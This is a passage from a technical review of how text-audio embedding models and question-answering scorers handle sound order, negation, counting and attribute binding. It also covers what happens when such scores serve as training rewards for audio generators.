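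| CompA-CLAP | GPT-4's edits; templates | Natural recordings with annotators' captions | Different authors, but mostly the same AudioSet source |
| TeminAL | ESC-50 labels with "before", "after" and "while" | ESC-50 labels with "before" and "while" | Hardly, apart from the unseen form |

Two findings support the objection. TeminAL improved only slightly on the unseen form, and Ghosh and colleagues found that CompA-CLAP did worse on connecting words absent from its training, though they give no figures.

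The best evidence against it is CompA-CLAP's result on TeminAL's test. Sinha and colleagues built that test from other recordings and with their own caption format, yet CompA-CLAP scored 54.5% on the "before" and "while" captions, matching the model trained for them. Its earlier training had included ESC-50 clips, but only as single sounds, so some of what it learned about order evidently carries over to new combinations. The AudioLDM ratings are similar evidence for T-CLAP.

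The ability that carries over may still be simpler than understanding the connecting words. In the phrases that Yuan and colleagues give for their spliced recordings, "followed by" and "and then", the sound named first is also the one that comes first. The same is true of "succeeded by", "preceding" and "prior to" in the published examples from CompA's order set, and TeminAL's test, as described, uses "before" but not "after". A model that only matched the order in which sounds are named to the order in which they occur would do well on all of these but fail on "after".

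A better test would give the model a recording of a dog and then a car with three captions:

- a dog barks before a car passes
- a car passes after a dog barks
- a car passes before a dog barks

A model would pass only if it scored both true captions higher than the false one. Random guessing would pass a third of the time. None of the three papers reports such a test. Cheng and Lerch didn't test these models on their mirrored mixes, which would also be independent of the training data.

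### Do hard negatives harm the model?

Image-text researchers have used hard negatives for longer than text-audio researchers, and they disagree about their value. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that the gains often don't carry over to slightly different tests, and that the training can worsen ordinary search and classification.

Their comparison includes two related tests, SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. In SugarCrepe, a model must score a true caption above a false one. SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption in different words, and both must score above the false one. The table gives accuracy in per cent for false captions with one word replaced and with two words swapped. It also gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and recall at 5 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs.

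| Model | Replaced: one true caption | Replaced: two true captions | Swapped: one true caption | Swapped: two true captions | ImageNet | COCO search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, two versions | 80.0–80.4 | 69.5–70.1 | 62.5–62.7 | 43.8–45.7 | 63.3–68.4 | 65.4–67.6 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 73.9 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 56.5 | 74.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 71.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
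| CLIC | 85.8 | 76.6 | 72.5 | 59.0 | 66.6 | 67.4 |

The four models listed below CLIP were all trained with hard negatives. CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM support the argument because they beat CLIP when there is one true caption but score well below it when there are two. With two true captions, they do no better on swapped words than guessing, which would score 33%. NegCLIP and CLIC fit the argument less well because they beat CLIP on swapped words in both tests.

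*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) describes a mechanism that could produce such failures. Models trained on hard negatives became oversensitive to harmless rewording, especially when it resembled the edits used in training. If a model has only seen swaps that make a caption false, it may learn to give any swapped caption a lower score. The training also lowered the score of the original, true caption. The contrastive loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the scores of right and wrong captions. A similar drop could matter for audio if a developer compares CLAP scores with a fixed threshold.

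Pham and colleagues propose an alternative, C²LIP, which uses no wrong captions of this kind. It extracts short phrases such as "a red couch" from the captions and matches each one with the image. Other images in the batch may well contain a couch or something red, so the model has to connect the two. C²LIP starts from SigLIP, an image-text model. On tests with two true captions, it raised SigLIP's score from 73.8% to 79.7% for replaced words and from 48.0% to 55.2% for swapped words. COCO recall also rose, from 78.9% to 82.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%.

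These results show that hard negatives aren't necessary for progress on binding. They are weaker evidence that hard negatives cause the damage, because the models also differ in their starting points and training data. NegCLIP and FineCLIP both trained on COCO and scored almost the same on ImageNet (55.7% and 55.8%), although Pham and colleagues list FineCLIP with the models for fine detail instead of those for composition. The narrow training data may therefore explain much of NegCLIP's drop in ImageNet accuracy. A fair test would train the same model on the same images with and without hard negatives.

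Nobody seems to have replied directly to Pham and colleagues, but two other papers are relevant to the dispute. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) presents its new loss as compatible with hard negatives and reports further gains from combining it with NegCLIP's approach. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced CLIC, shows how to make hard negatives less misleading. CLIC places two images side by side and pairs the result with four true captions and one false one. One true caption only reverses the order of the two sentences, while the false caption swaps a word in one sentence with a word in the other. The model is therefore trained on some rearrangements that preserve the meaning as well as some that change it. CLIC's good results with two true captions suggest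 that this helps, although its text encoder is slightly worse than CLIP's at telling the captions apart without the image.

For sound, the effects on ordinary tasks are mostly small. The table compares each model with the one it started from.

| Model | AudioCaps, recall at 10 | Clotho, recall at 10 | ESC-50 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CLAP | 84.1% → 86.9% | 51.2% → 53.6% | 91.0% → 96.5% |
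| CompA-CLAP | 89.6% → 90.2% | 56.9% → 56.1% | 90.2% → 89.1% |
| TeminAL | 82.0% → 82.1% | 54.1% → 54.7% | 82.6% → 75.1% |

T-CLAP's gains may come from its extra data, and its ESC-50 result benefits from training on other clips of the same classes. TeminAL lost 7.5 points on ESC-50 even though it trained only on ESC-50. But without the hard negatives ($\alpha=0$) it scored only 77.3% on the corresponding task, compared with 75.1% with them, so the narrow training data again seems to account for most of the loss.

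It is less clear for sound whether this training makes models oversensitive to rewording. In CompA-CLAP, GPT-4 captions mistakenly treated as false could encourage oversensitivity, while the several true captions in the second stage could reduce it. Woo and colleagues tracked the effects of rewording in six audio search models, but not in T-CLAP, CompA-CLAP or TeminAL.

### Newer audio models, negation and number

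*Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) introduced AF-CLAP, which comes closest to combining the two sides of the image debate. In its training data, each recording has several true captions in different words, so that "helicopter" and "chopper" get similar embeddings. Each true caption also has false versions with changed order or attributes. AF-CLAP did well in search and classification, but neither task tests order separately from sound recognition. Other recent work, including *TACOS* and Kaloga and Kodrasi's model, aims to improve timing without reversed captions.

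One audio model does train on negation. Vasilakis and colleagues trained a music CLAP from scratch and added a loss for captions whose statements they had all negated, such as "not rock" and "no guitar" for a rock tune with guitar:

$$L=L_{\text{CLAP}}+k\left(1+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos(c_i,\bar c_i)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedding of the original caption, $\bar c_i$ is that of the negated one and $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The term in brackets is zero when every $\bar c_i$ points exactly opposite to its $c_i$. Kuan and Lee found that "no" barely changes the embeddings from ordinary CLAP text encoders, so pushing the two apart is a reasonable start.

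But the added loss term doesn't use audio. A model can satisfy it by moving every caption with a negative word away from the rest, without learning which property the word denies. That fits the earlier finding that the model failed to tell half-negated captions from fully negated ones. With $k=0.01$, recall at 10 fell to almost zero for both kinds. Recall should fall for captions that deny what a song contains, but this result doesn't show whether the model would match a song to a caption that correctly says what it lacks. Training with this loss and training with the true denials described earlier both slightly worsened ordinary search.

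None of these audio models trains on captions with wrong numbers. In the prompt that Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4, one example caption says a man "speaks twice", and every wrong version keeps the "twice", so the word doesn't help separate true captions from false ones. Training on captions with wrong numbers more than doubled CLIP's counting accuracy in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*. Suitable recordings would be easy to make, because a program that can splice together the sounds of a dog and a car can also splice together two or four barks.

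## Larger models and question-answering scorers

Training on wrong captions doesn't change CLAP's basic design, which uses cosine similarity to compare the outputs of two fairly small, separate encoders. A larger or better-trained model should do well with the same comparison if the encoders are the problem. If the problem is the comparison itself, even a large model should fail when it has to compress the audio and the text into one vector each, and improve when it processes them together.

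### Scaling up CLAP

CLAP2 is the largest attempt so far to improve CLAP with more data. Wijngaard and colleagues trained it in five sizes, from 27 million to 340 million parameters, on nearly 600 times as many pairs as LAION-CLAP. But none of the 30 tasks in their main benchmark, MAEB, tests order, negation, counting or attribute binding. Eighteen tasks concern speech, six concern music, and the other six are three text searches and one task each for recognising bird species, tagging sounds and grouping vehicle noises. Their second benchmark, HEAR, evaluates audio embeddings without text. For the third, MSEB, they report only averages over groups of tasks, and no group isolates any of the four properties.

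The MAEB averages by type of audio show where the extra data helped.

| Model | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 26.4% | 68.4% | 28.3% |
| CLAP2, 27 million parameters | 46.0% | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| CLAP2, 340 million parameters | 54.6% | 76.2% | 27.9% |

All of CLAP2's lead over LAION-CLAP comes from speech and music. On other sounds, performance levelled off at little more than 1% of the largest training budget. In one experiment, training only on long captions gave almost the same overall average (38.5%) as training only on short ones (38.6%). If long captions help with arrangement, these tasks would not show it.

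### Embeddings from an audio language model

An audio language model can already answer questions about sound, so its internal features may contain more information than CLAP's about how sounds are arranged. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (Yoo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) turned three such models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, into embedding models. The same transformer processes the caption and the recording in separate passes. The model averages the last layer's features over all positions, and a small network reduces the result to 512 numbers. Training left the original weights unchanged and fitted 11 to 16 million added parameters with the ordinary contrastive loss.

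This training is essential. Recall at 10 on AudioCaps was 2.3% for embeddings taken directly from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 84.5% after training. M2D-CLAP, which has only about 200 million parameters, reached 88.3%. On MECAT, a collection chosen to avoid overlap with the training data, the two models were level at 33.5% and 33.6%.

Yoo and colleagues also wrote queries such as "Heavy rain and wind on metal surfaces without thunder or engine noise". Each query has a correct recording and a similar-sounding distractor, and a model succeeds if its first ten results include the correct recording but not the distractor. Their model succeeded 34.6% of the time and M2D-CLAP 30.3%. They attribute the gain mainly to audio embeddings that place similar recordings farther apart. Their model's text embeddings responded to the word order that marks what to exclude, but so did those of CLAP models. A larger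 language model therefore brought no clear advantage in handling "without".

### ReasonAudio: searching by arrangement

ReasonAudio allows a broader comparison between CLAP and these larger embedding models. Zhang and colleagues collected 200 single sounds from public libraries, checked each by listening, and left out overlapping categories such as "music" and "violin". They made 10,000 clips, each combining up to eight of these sounds. The sounds play in sequence in 6,000 clips and simultaneously in the other 4,000. Since they knew when each sound started and stopped, they could work out which clips satisfied a query. GPT-5.5 checked these matches against the labels and times, without access to the audio.

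Five subtasks use these clips, with 200 template-based queries each. The sixth has 100 handwritten queries and 1,000 real recordings from AudioSet. GPT-5.5 matched these queries to recordings using annotated times, and people listened to every match.

| Subtask | What the right clip must have | Average number of right clips |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | the requested sounds, without an excluded one | 5.2 |
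| Order | sounds in the stated order | 1.6 |
| Overlap | sounds at the same time | 1.3 |
| Duration | a sound of the stated length | 46.4 |
| Mix | a combination of these conditions | 1.0 |
| Natural | a combination, in real recordings | 3.6 |

The researchers tested 11 systems. In four, an audio language model describes each clip in words, and a text embedding model then compares the description with the query. Three are CLIP-style contrastive models, including LAION-CLAP, and four take embeddings from multimodal language models. The next table shows the percentage of queries for which each system ranked a correct clip first. The overall score also includes a measure of the first ten results that gives more credit for correct clips nearer the top.

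| System | Negation | Order | Overlap | Duration | Mix | Natural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio + BGE-M3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio + Qwen3-Embedding | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Step-Audio + BGE-M3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Step-Audio + Qwen3-Embedding | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| CLAP | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
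| AudioCLIP | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Wav2CLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| LCO-Embedding-3B | 3.0 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| LCO-Embedding-7B | 2.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 18.5 |
| e5-omni-7B | 10.0 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| OmniEmbed-7B | 5.5 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 20.7 |

OmniEmbed's overall score is about twice CLAP's, but about five sixths of its lead comes from the order and mix subtasks. On real recordings, CLAP ranked a correct clip first slightly more often than any other system, although with 100 queries it is effectively tied with e5-omni and OmniEmbed. No system did well on negation.

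These searches test recognition as well as arrangement, because a system also has to identify up to eight sounds in each clip. Larger models may do better on order partly because they recognise more of the sounds. To remove that difficulty, the researchers replaced the audio with accurate written descriptions generated from the known labels and times. Qwen3-Embedding then ranked a correct clip first for 65.0% of order queries, 89.0% of overlap queries and 98.5% of mix queries. Comparing two separately computed vectors can therefore work for some kinds of arrangement, at least between texts. The model reached only 17.5% on negation and 38.0% on duration, so much of the difficulty with these two remains even without sound recognition.

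A model's MAEB average is also a poor guide to how well it handles arrangement. In the tables of Wijngaard and colleagues, OmniEmbed averages 43.9%, below LCO-Embedding-7B (53.5%) and the largest CLAP2 (53.6%), but it beats LCO-Embedding-7B on ReasonAudio.

### One model as embedder and as answerer

OmniEmbed was built from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which can also answer questions directly. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models on pairs of clips that both contained the requested sounds, with only one clip satisfying the whole query. They counted the clip with the higher cosine similarity to the query as OmniEmbed's choice, and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and human listeners to pick one of the two clips. Guessing would score 50%.

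| Ability | OmniEmbed | Its generative backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Order | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| Overlap | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Duration | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 70.6% |

The two duration figures follow from the published averages. People averaged 95.6% and scored 97.5% on duration, so the queries were clear enough to answer.

Each ability is tested with only 40 queries, so random guessing would score between 35% and 65% about 95% of the time. OmniEmbed's 30.0% on negation is below that range, so the model probably does tend to choose the wrong clip. This would happen if naming an excluded sound raises the score of clips that contain it. Its 67.5% on order is just above the range, and both duration scores are within it.

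The backbone got 30 negation queries right and OmniEmbed got 12, a difference large enough for this sample to show that the backbone is better at negation. On order, the backbone got 34 right and OmniEmbed got 27, which could be chance. The two models scored nearly the same on overlap and duration. Negation accounts for 18 of the backbone's 27 extra correct answers, so its higher average (70.6% versus 53.8%) doesn't show a general advantage across all four abilities.

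Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so the large gap on negation suggests that size isn't the main obstacle there. But OmniEmbed differs from the backbone in training as well as in scoring method, and its further training for search may have weakened abilities that the backbone had. A fairer test would give the question-answering model and the embedding model the same further training.

The test also does not reverse the query to check whether a model scores one recording higher regardless of the query. In the negation pairs, for instance, a model could do well by giving the clip with fewer sounds a higher score. Scoring both clips against "with thunder" as well as "without thunder" would reveal this bias.

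### Matching frames and events

Another option is to keep separate encoders but compare smaller units than whole captions and recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with MGA-CLAP in *Advancing Multi-grained Alignment for Contrastive Language-Audio Pre-training*. They noticed that ordinary CLAP scored the audio as highly similar to "alarm" throughout a clip in which the alarm sounded only twice, for less than two seconds each time.

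MGA-CLAP describes both sides with the same 4,096 learned vectors, called codewords. For a recording with frame features $P_1,\ldots,P_T$, the score of codeword $z_k$ is

$$s_k=\frac1\eta\max_j\,P_j\cdot z_k$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling constant. The model turns these scores into weights, most of them zero, and adds up the weighted codewords to get the recording's embedding. It treats the words of a caption in the same way. One codeword, for example, responds both to barking in a recording and to names such as "bark" and "yip".

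This helps the model locate sounds. On one detection test, its score rose from 13.1% to 26.4%, while recall at 1 on AudioCaps rose only from 39.7% to 41.8%. But taking the maximum over time loses the order of the sounds unless the frame features already encode it. Li and colleagues also removed the step in the last audio layer that mixes information from different moments. Each frame then better reflects the sound at that moment, but may contain less information about what came before.

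Binding could suffer in a similar way. The model has different codewords for male and female speech, so a codeword can represent a combination. But if laughter and babies have separate codewords, their maxima may come from different moments, and nothing records whether the baby laughed. The loss gives more weight to similar wrong captions, but only to those already in the batch. The published tests cover search, classification and locating sounds, but none of the four properties.

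ELSA, the metric by Suzuki and colleagues, compares whole events instead of frames. GPT-5.2 writes a short phrase for each event in the caption, such as "dog barking", and Human-CLAP computes embeddings for the phrases and for the sounds that a separation model extracts to match them. With $M$ events, let $f_{ij}$ be the similarity between phrase $i$ and extracted sound $j$. One half of the event score is

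$$R=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\max_j f_{ij}-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}f_{ij}\right)$$

which is high if every phrase matches one sound much better than the others. The other half, $P$, does the same for each sound across the phrases. ELSA combines them as $y_{\text{event}}=2PR/(P+R)$ and adds the ordinary Human-CLAP score for the whole clip, $y_{\text{whole}}$:

$$y=0.4^M\,y_{\text{whole}}+(1-0.4^M)\,y_{\text{event}}$$

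The formula shows why ELSA still doesn't model order. "A dog barks, then a car passes" and its reverse give the same two phrases, and therefore the same extracted sounds and event score. Their scores can differ only through $y_{\text{whole}}$, which has a weight of 0.16 for two events, so ELSA should choose the same caption as Human-CLAP every time. ELSA and Human-CLAP are close on CompA's order items, with 28.0% and 25.3% of the paired caption choices right. The small difference may come from paired captions that GPT-5.2 splits into different phrases.

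Swapping attributes does change the phrases, from "baby laughing" and "woman crying" to "woman laughing" and "baby crying". ELSA should therefore help more with binding than with order, and it does when choosing between recordings. It scores 16.2% on attributes, compared with 3.6% for Human-CLAP, and 15.5% on order, compared with 7.3%. The gain on order is harder to explain because the event score should favour the same recording for both captions. All four scores are still low, and short phrases like "dog barking" can't include a number or a negation.

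### Asking whether the caption fits

*AQAScore* gives up separate embeddings altogether. An audio language model receives the recording together with the question "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the caption and a request to answer yes or no. The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the probability of the two answers:

$$\text{AQAScore}(a,t)=\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid a,q(t))}{p(\text{Yes}\mid a,q(t))+p(\text{No}\mid a,q(t))}$$

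Here $a$ is the recording and $q(t)$ is the question about caption $t$. For instance, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model can relate each word of the caption to every moment of the recording, instead of comparing a summary of each. Its answers reflect the order of events even though the question doesn't mention order.

The next table gives the CompA results in per cent, with paired caption choice under "text" and paired recording choice under "audio". AF3 is Audio Flamingo 3, an audio language model with 7 billion parameters. The LAION-CLAP versions are named after their training data.

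| Scorer | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attributes: text | Attributes: audio | Attributes: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.0 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| AQAScore, AF3 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
| AQAScore, AF3-Think | 42.3 | 27.8 | 17.0 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 11.7 |
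| AQAScore, AF3-Chat | 24.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| LAION-CLAP, music + AudioSet | 14.8 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 37.1 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| LAION-CLAP, 630k + AudioSet | 19.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| LAION-CLAP, music + speech + AudioSet | 15.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| LAION-CLAP, music + speech | 17.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
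| LAION-CLAP, 630k-best | 21.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 11.2 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's group score on order is ten times that of the best LAION-CLAP version but still far below the 87.4% that people achieve. The 67.0% result on order is also good evidence that the score detects order, since a scorer that couldn't detect order could reach only about 50%. The best result on attributes, 44.2%, is below that 50%, and CompA-CLAP matches it with ordinary embeddings.

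Processing the caption and the recording together isn't enough. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen does much worse than the larger one, and AF3-Chat, which had extra training for conversation, does worse than the basic AF3. *AQAScore* suggests that this extra training made the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" less informative.

The method used to get a score from the model also affects how well it matches listeners' ratings. On RELATE, a set of generated clips rated by listeners, the score from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a correlation of 0.544 with the ratings. Asking the same model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead gave a correlation of 0.435, slightly below the 0.448 of the best LAION-CLAP version. Having the model first describe the clip and then rate the description gave 0.405.

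The question-answering score's advantage over CLAP is smaller, and sometimes absent, when arrangement isn't the main issue. For prompts with two sounds, it matched listeners' choice between two generated clips 71.0% of the time, against 69.0% for the best LAION-CLAP version. For prompts with three sounds, it did so 67.8% of the time, against 61.9%. LAION-CLAP was better at predicting which of two AudioCaps descriptions people preferred (73.0% against 69.5%). The question-answering score tended to be higher for event-by-event lists, even where people preferred a short summary such as "A man speaks and runs a machine". But it was better than LAION-CLAP at rejecting captions that named a wrong sound (98.7% correct against 91.8%).

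These tests don't cover negation or counts. The backbone scored 75% on ReasonAudio's negation pairs, which suggests that asking a yes/no question could help with absent sounds, but that result comes from only 40 queries. Counting seems less likely to improve, since audio language models often miscount sounds themselves.

### What each kind of score costs

CLAP embeddings take little compute to reuse. The largest CLAP2 model needs about 293 billion arithmetic operations to encode a recording of average length and 65 billion to encode a caption. A search tool can encode its recordings once and store the embeddings. After encoding a new caption, it needs only about 20 million more operations to compare that caption with 10,000 stored embeddings.

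Scoring with a yes/no question requires a new pass through the language model for every pair of caption and recording. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token, the unit in which the model processes words and audio. If the model has 7 billion parameters and the recording and question together take up 400 tokens, one score takes about 5.6 trillion operations.

| Scorer | One new caption and one new recording | One new caption and 10,000 stored recordings |
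|---|---|---|
| CLAP2, largest version | 358 billion operations | about 65 billion |
| Yes/no question, 7 billion parameters | about 5,600 billion | about 56 million billion |

The question-answering scorer thus needs about 16 times as much computation for a single pair, but nearly a million times as much for the search. Storing some of the model's intermediate results for each recording would reduce the computation but take far more space than storing one vector. The computation is manageable for evaluating a few thousand generated clips, and the *AQAScore* experiments with open models ran on a single consumer graphics card.

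Embeddings from large audio language models take more compute than CLAP's, but a search tool can store them in the same way. MGA-CLAP also keeps one vector per recording. ELSA can't store its event embeddings in advance, because the sounds it extracts depend on the caption. It has to run one separation per event for every new pair of caption and recording.

A search tool could combine the methods by using embeddings to find the 100 best matches and asking the yes/no question only about those. That would cut the number of questions to a hundredth. The combination should suit queries about order, because CLAP gives a recording and its reversed version similar scores, so both are likely to make the shortlist. It suits negation less well. For "rain without thunder", the embeddings may fill the shortlist with thunderstorms, and the language model can't recover a recording that isn't on it.

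## What happens when the score is used as a training reward

When developers use a CLAP score to train a generator, the score's blind spots can affect the generated audio. Developers use the score either to pick good and bad examples from the generator's own output or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### From a score to a training signal

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024) had the generator Tango produce sets of four clips for AudioCaps captions. The clip with the highest CLAP score in each set became the winner and the other three the losers. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Tango to make winners more likely relative to losers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

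Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated this over five rounds in *TangoFlux*. In each round, their generator produced five clips for each of 20,000 prompts, and they paired the highest-scoring clip with the lowest-scoring one. For music, *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) combines the CLAP score with a separate rating of production quality, because the CLAP score is meant to capture only how well the music fits the text, for example in genre.

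Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, used the score directly as a reward. Their method, GRPO, generates a group of clips for one prompt and compares each clip's reward $R_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes clips with a positive $A_i$ more likely and clips with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

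All these methods compare different recordings under the same prompt, so a reward should be tested on whether it picks the right recording for a caption. Testing whether it picks the right caption for a recording is much less informative, because adding the same amount to the score of every clip for a prompt can change which caption wins but changes neither the ranking of the clips nor $A_i$. CLAP did poorly on the relevant test, scoring far below chance on CompA's paired recording choices.

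In the earlier invented example, the model scored the correct caption higher for each recording, but it scored the recording of the baby laughing above the other recording under both captions. Used as a reward, this score would push the generator towards a laughing baby even when the prompt describes a laughing woman.

### What ideal training would do

The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the generator for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the starting model produces clip $x$ for prompt $c$, and $\pi(x\mid c)$ the probability after training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

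$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_0(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the generated clips. The second grows as the new model departs from the old one, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{\pi_0(x\mid c)\,e^{R(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

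$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi^*(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The expectation in the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each clip a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{R/\beta}$.

If the clips for a prompt are divided into two groups, A and B, and every clip within a group has the same reward, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(R_A-R_B)/\beta}$. The next table illustrates this with $\beta=0.02$ and does not report measurements of any generator. The starting rates and $\beta$ are invented, as are the scores for the baby and the woman from the earlier example. The two thunder margins are the averages that Kuan and Lee measured for LAION-CLAP on matched recordings.

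| Prompt | Outcome | Reward lead of that outcome | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog barks, then a car passes | events reversed | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| A baby laughs while a woman cries | right voices | +0.11 | 60% | 99.7% |
| A woman laughs while a baby cries | right voices | −0.09 | 60% | 2% |
| Dog and rain, with thunder | thunder present | +0.072 | 20% | 90% |
| Dog and rain, with no thunder | thunder present | +0.018 | 20% | 38% |

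If the score ignores order, training leaves the rate of reversed events at 40%, however long it runs. A score that favours one arrangement regardless of the prompt does more harm, because training then pushes all outputs towards that arrangement. This improves the outputs for prompts that ask for it but makes the rest worse.

Thunder, which the prompt forbids, becomes almost twice as common, rising from 20% to 38% of outputs, because the reward multiplies its odds by $e^{0.018/0.02}\approx 2.46$, from 0.25 to 0.61. The result depends heavily on $\beta$, and the rate would be 60% at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 28% at $\beta = 0.04$.

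A score that ignores order can still produce more clips in the right order. Suppose that half the clips for a prompt lack one of its two sounds, 30% have both in the right order and 20% have them reversed. If a complete clip scores 0.072 higher than an incomplete one, the same formula gives:

| Clip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One sound missing | 50% | 3% |
| Both sounds, right order | 30% | 58% |
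| Both sounds, reversed | 20% | 39% |

The share of fully correct clips nearly doubles, and listeners would probably notice the improvement. But 40% of the clips that contain every sound still have them in the wrong order, the same share as before. A test of a generator therefore needs to check whether the sounds are present separately from whether they are in the right order.

In actual training, unlike in this ideal case, clips with the same arrangement also differ in loudness, clarity and background, and the score may depend more on those differences than on the arrangement. CompA's two recordings usually come from different sources, so a higher score for one may have little to do with its arrangement. Such score differences could cancel out over many generated clips. The thunder margin is more worrying because it is an average over matched pairs.

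Training methods can also amplify a small margin. Hung and colleagues pair the highest-scoring clip with the lowest and ignore the size of the gap between them. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so if a fifth of the clips contain thunder and nothing else affects the score, $A_i$ is +2 for those clips and −0.5 for the others, whether the margin is 0.018 or 0.0018. In practice, other differences between the clips make up most of the spread and weaken this effect.

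### Presence and order after CLAP-ranked training

If the derivation is right, CLAP-ranked training should help a generator include the requested sounds but do little for their order. In *T2A-Feedback*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) first checked how well CLAP detects each kind of error. To test order, they reversed the events in the captions of 450 recordings with two events and 200 with three. To test presence, they added an event that wasn't in the recording to the caption. Guessing would be right half the time.

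| Change to the caption | CLAP chose the true caption |
|---|---|
| Two events reversed | 49.6% |
| Three events reversed | 53.7% |
| Event added, AudioCaps | 77.5% |
| Event added, Clotho | 86.4% |
| Event added, MusicCaps | 69.4% |

Both order results are consistent with guessing, while CLAP detected most of the added events. These tests measure choices between captions, but a reward is used to choose between recordings. The added events also make the false caption longer, which may affect its score.

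Kuan, Kim and colleagues (July 2026) ran a more direct test in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following via Fine-Grained Feedback*. They took the version of TangoFlux from before its CLAP-ranked training and trained two copies on different kinds of preference pair. For the first copy, they ranked candidate clips by CLAP score and paired the highest with the lowest. For the second, they used an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to judge whether each requested sound was present and in what order the sounds came.

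With the language model as judge, a winning clip had to contain every sound in the right order. A losing clip either lacked a sound or contained them all in the wrong order. In the second case, the generator trains on a pair in which both clips contain every sound and only the order determines the winner.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a larger model from the same family, evaluated the results. It assessed order only in clips it judged complete, which separates order from completeness as the derivation requires. The table gives percentages. The prompts with two, three and four sounds follow templates, and the "stories" are short narratives with two to four sounds.

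| Prompts | All sounds present: before | CLAP-ranked | Judge-ranked | Order right, if complete: before | CLAP-ranked | Judge-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 84.8 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Two sounds | 77.9 | 82.1 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| Three sounds | 48.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Four sounds | 24.0 | 31.0 | 41.3 | 31.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 |
| Stories | 43.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

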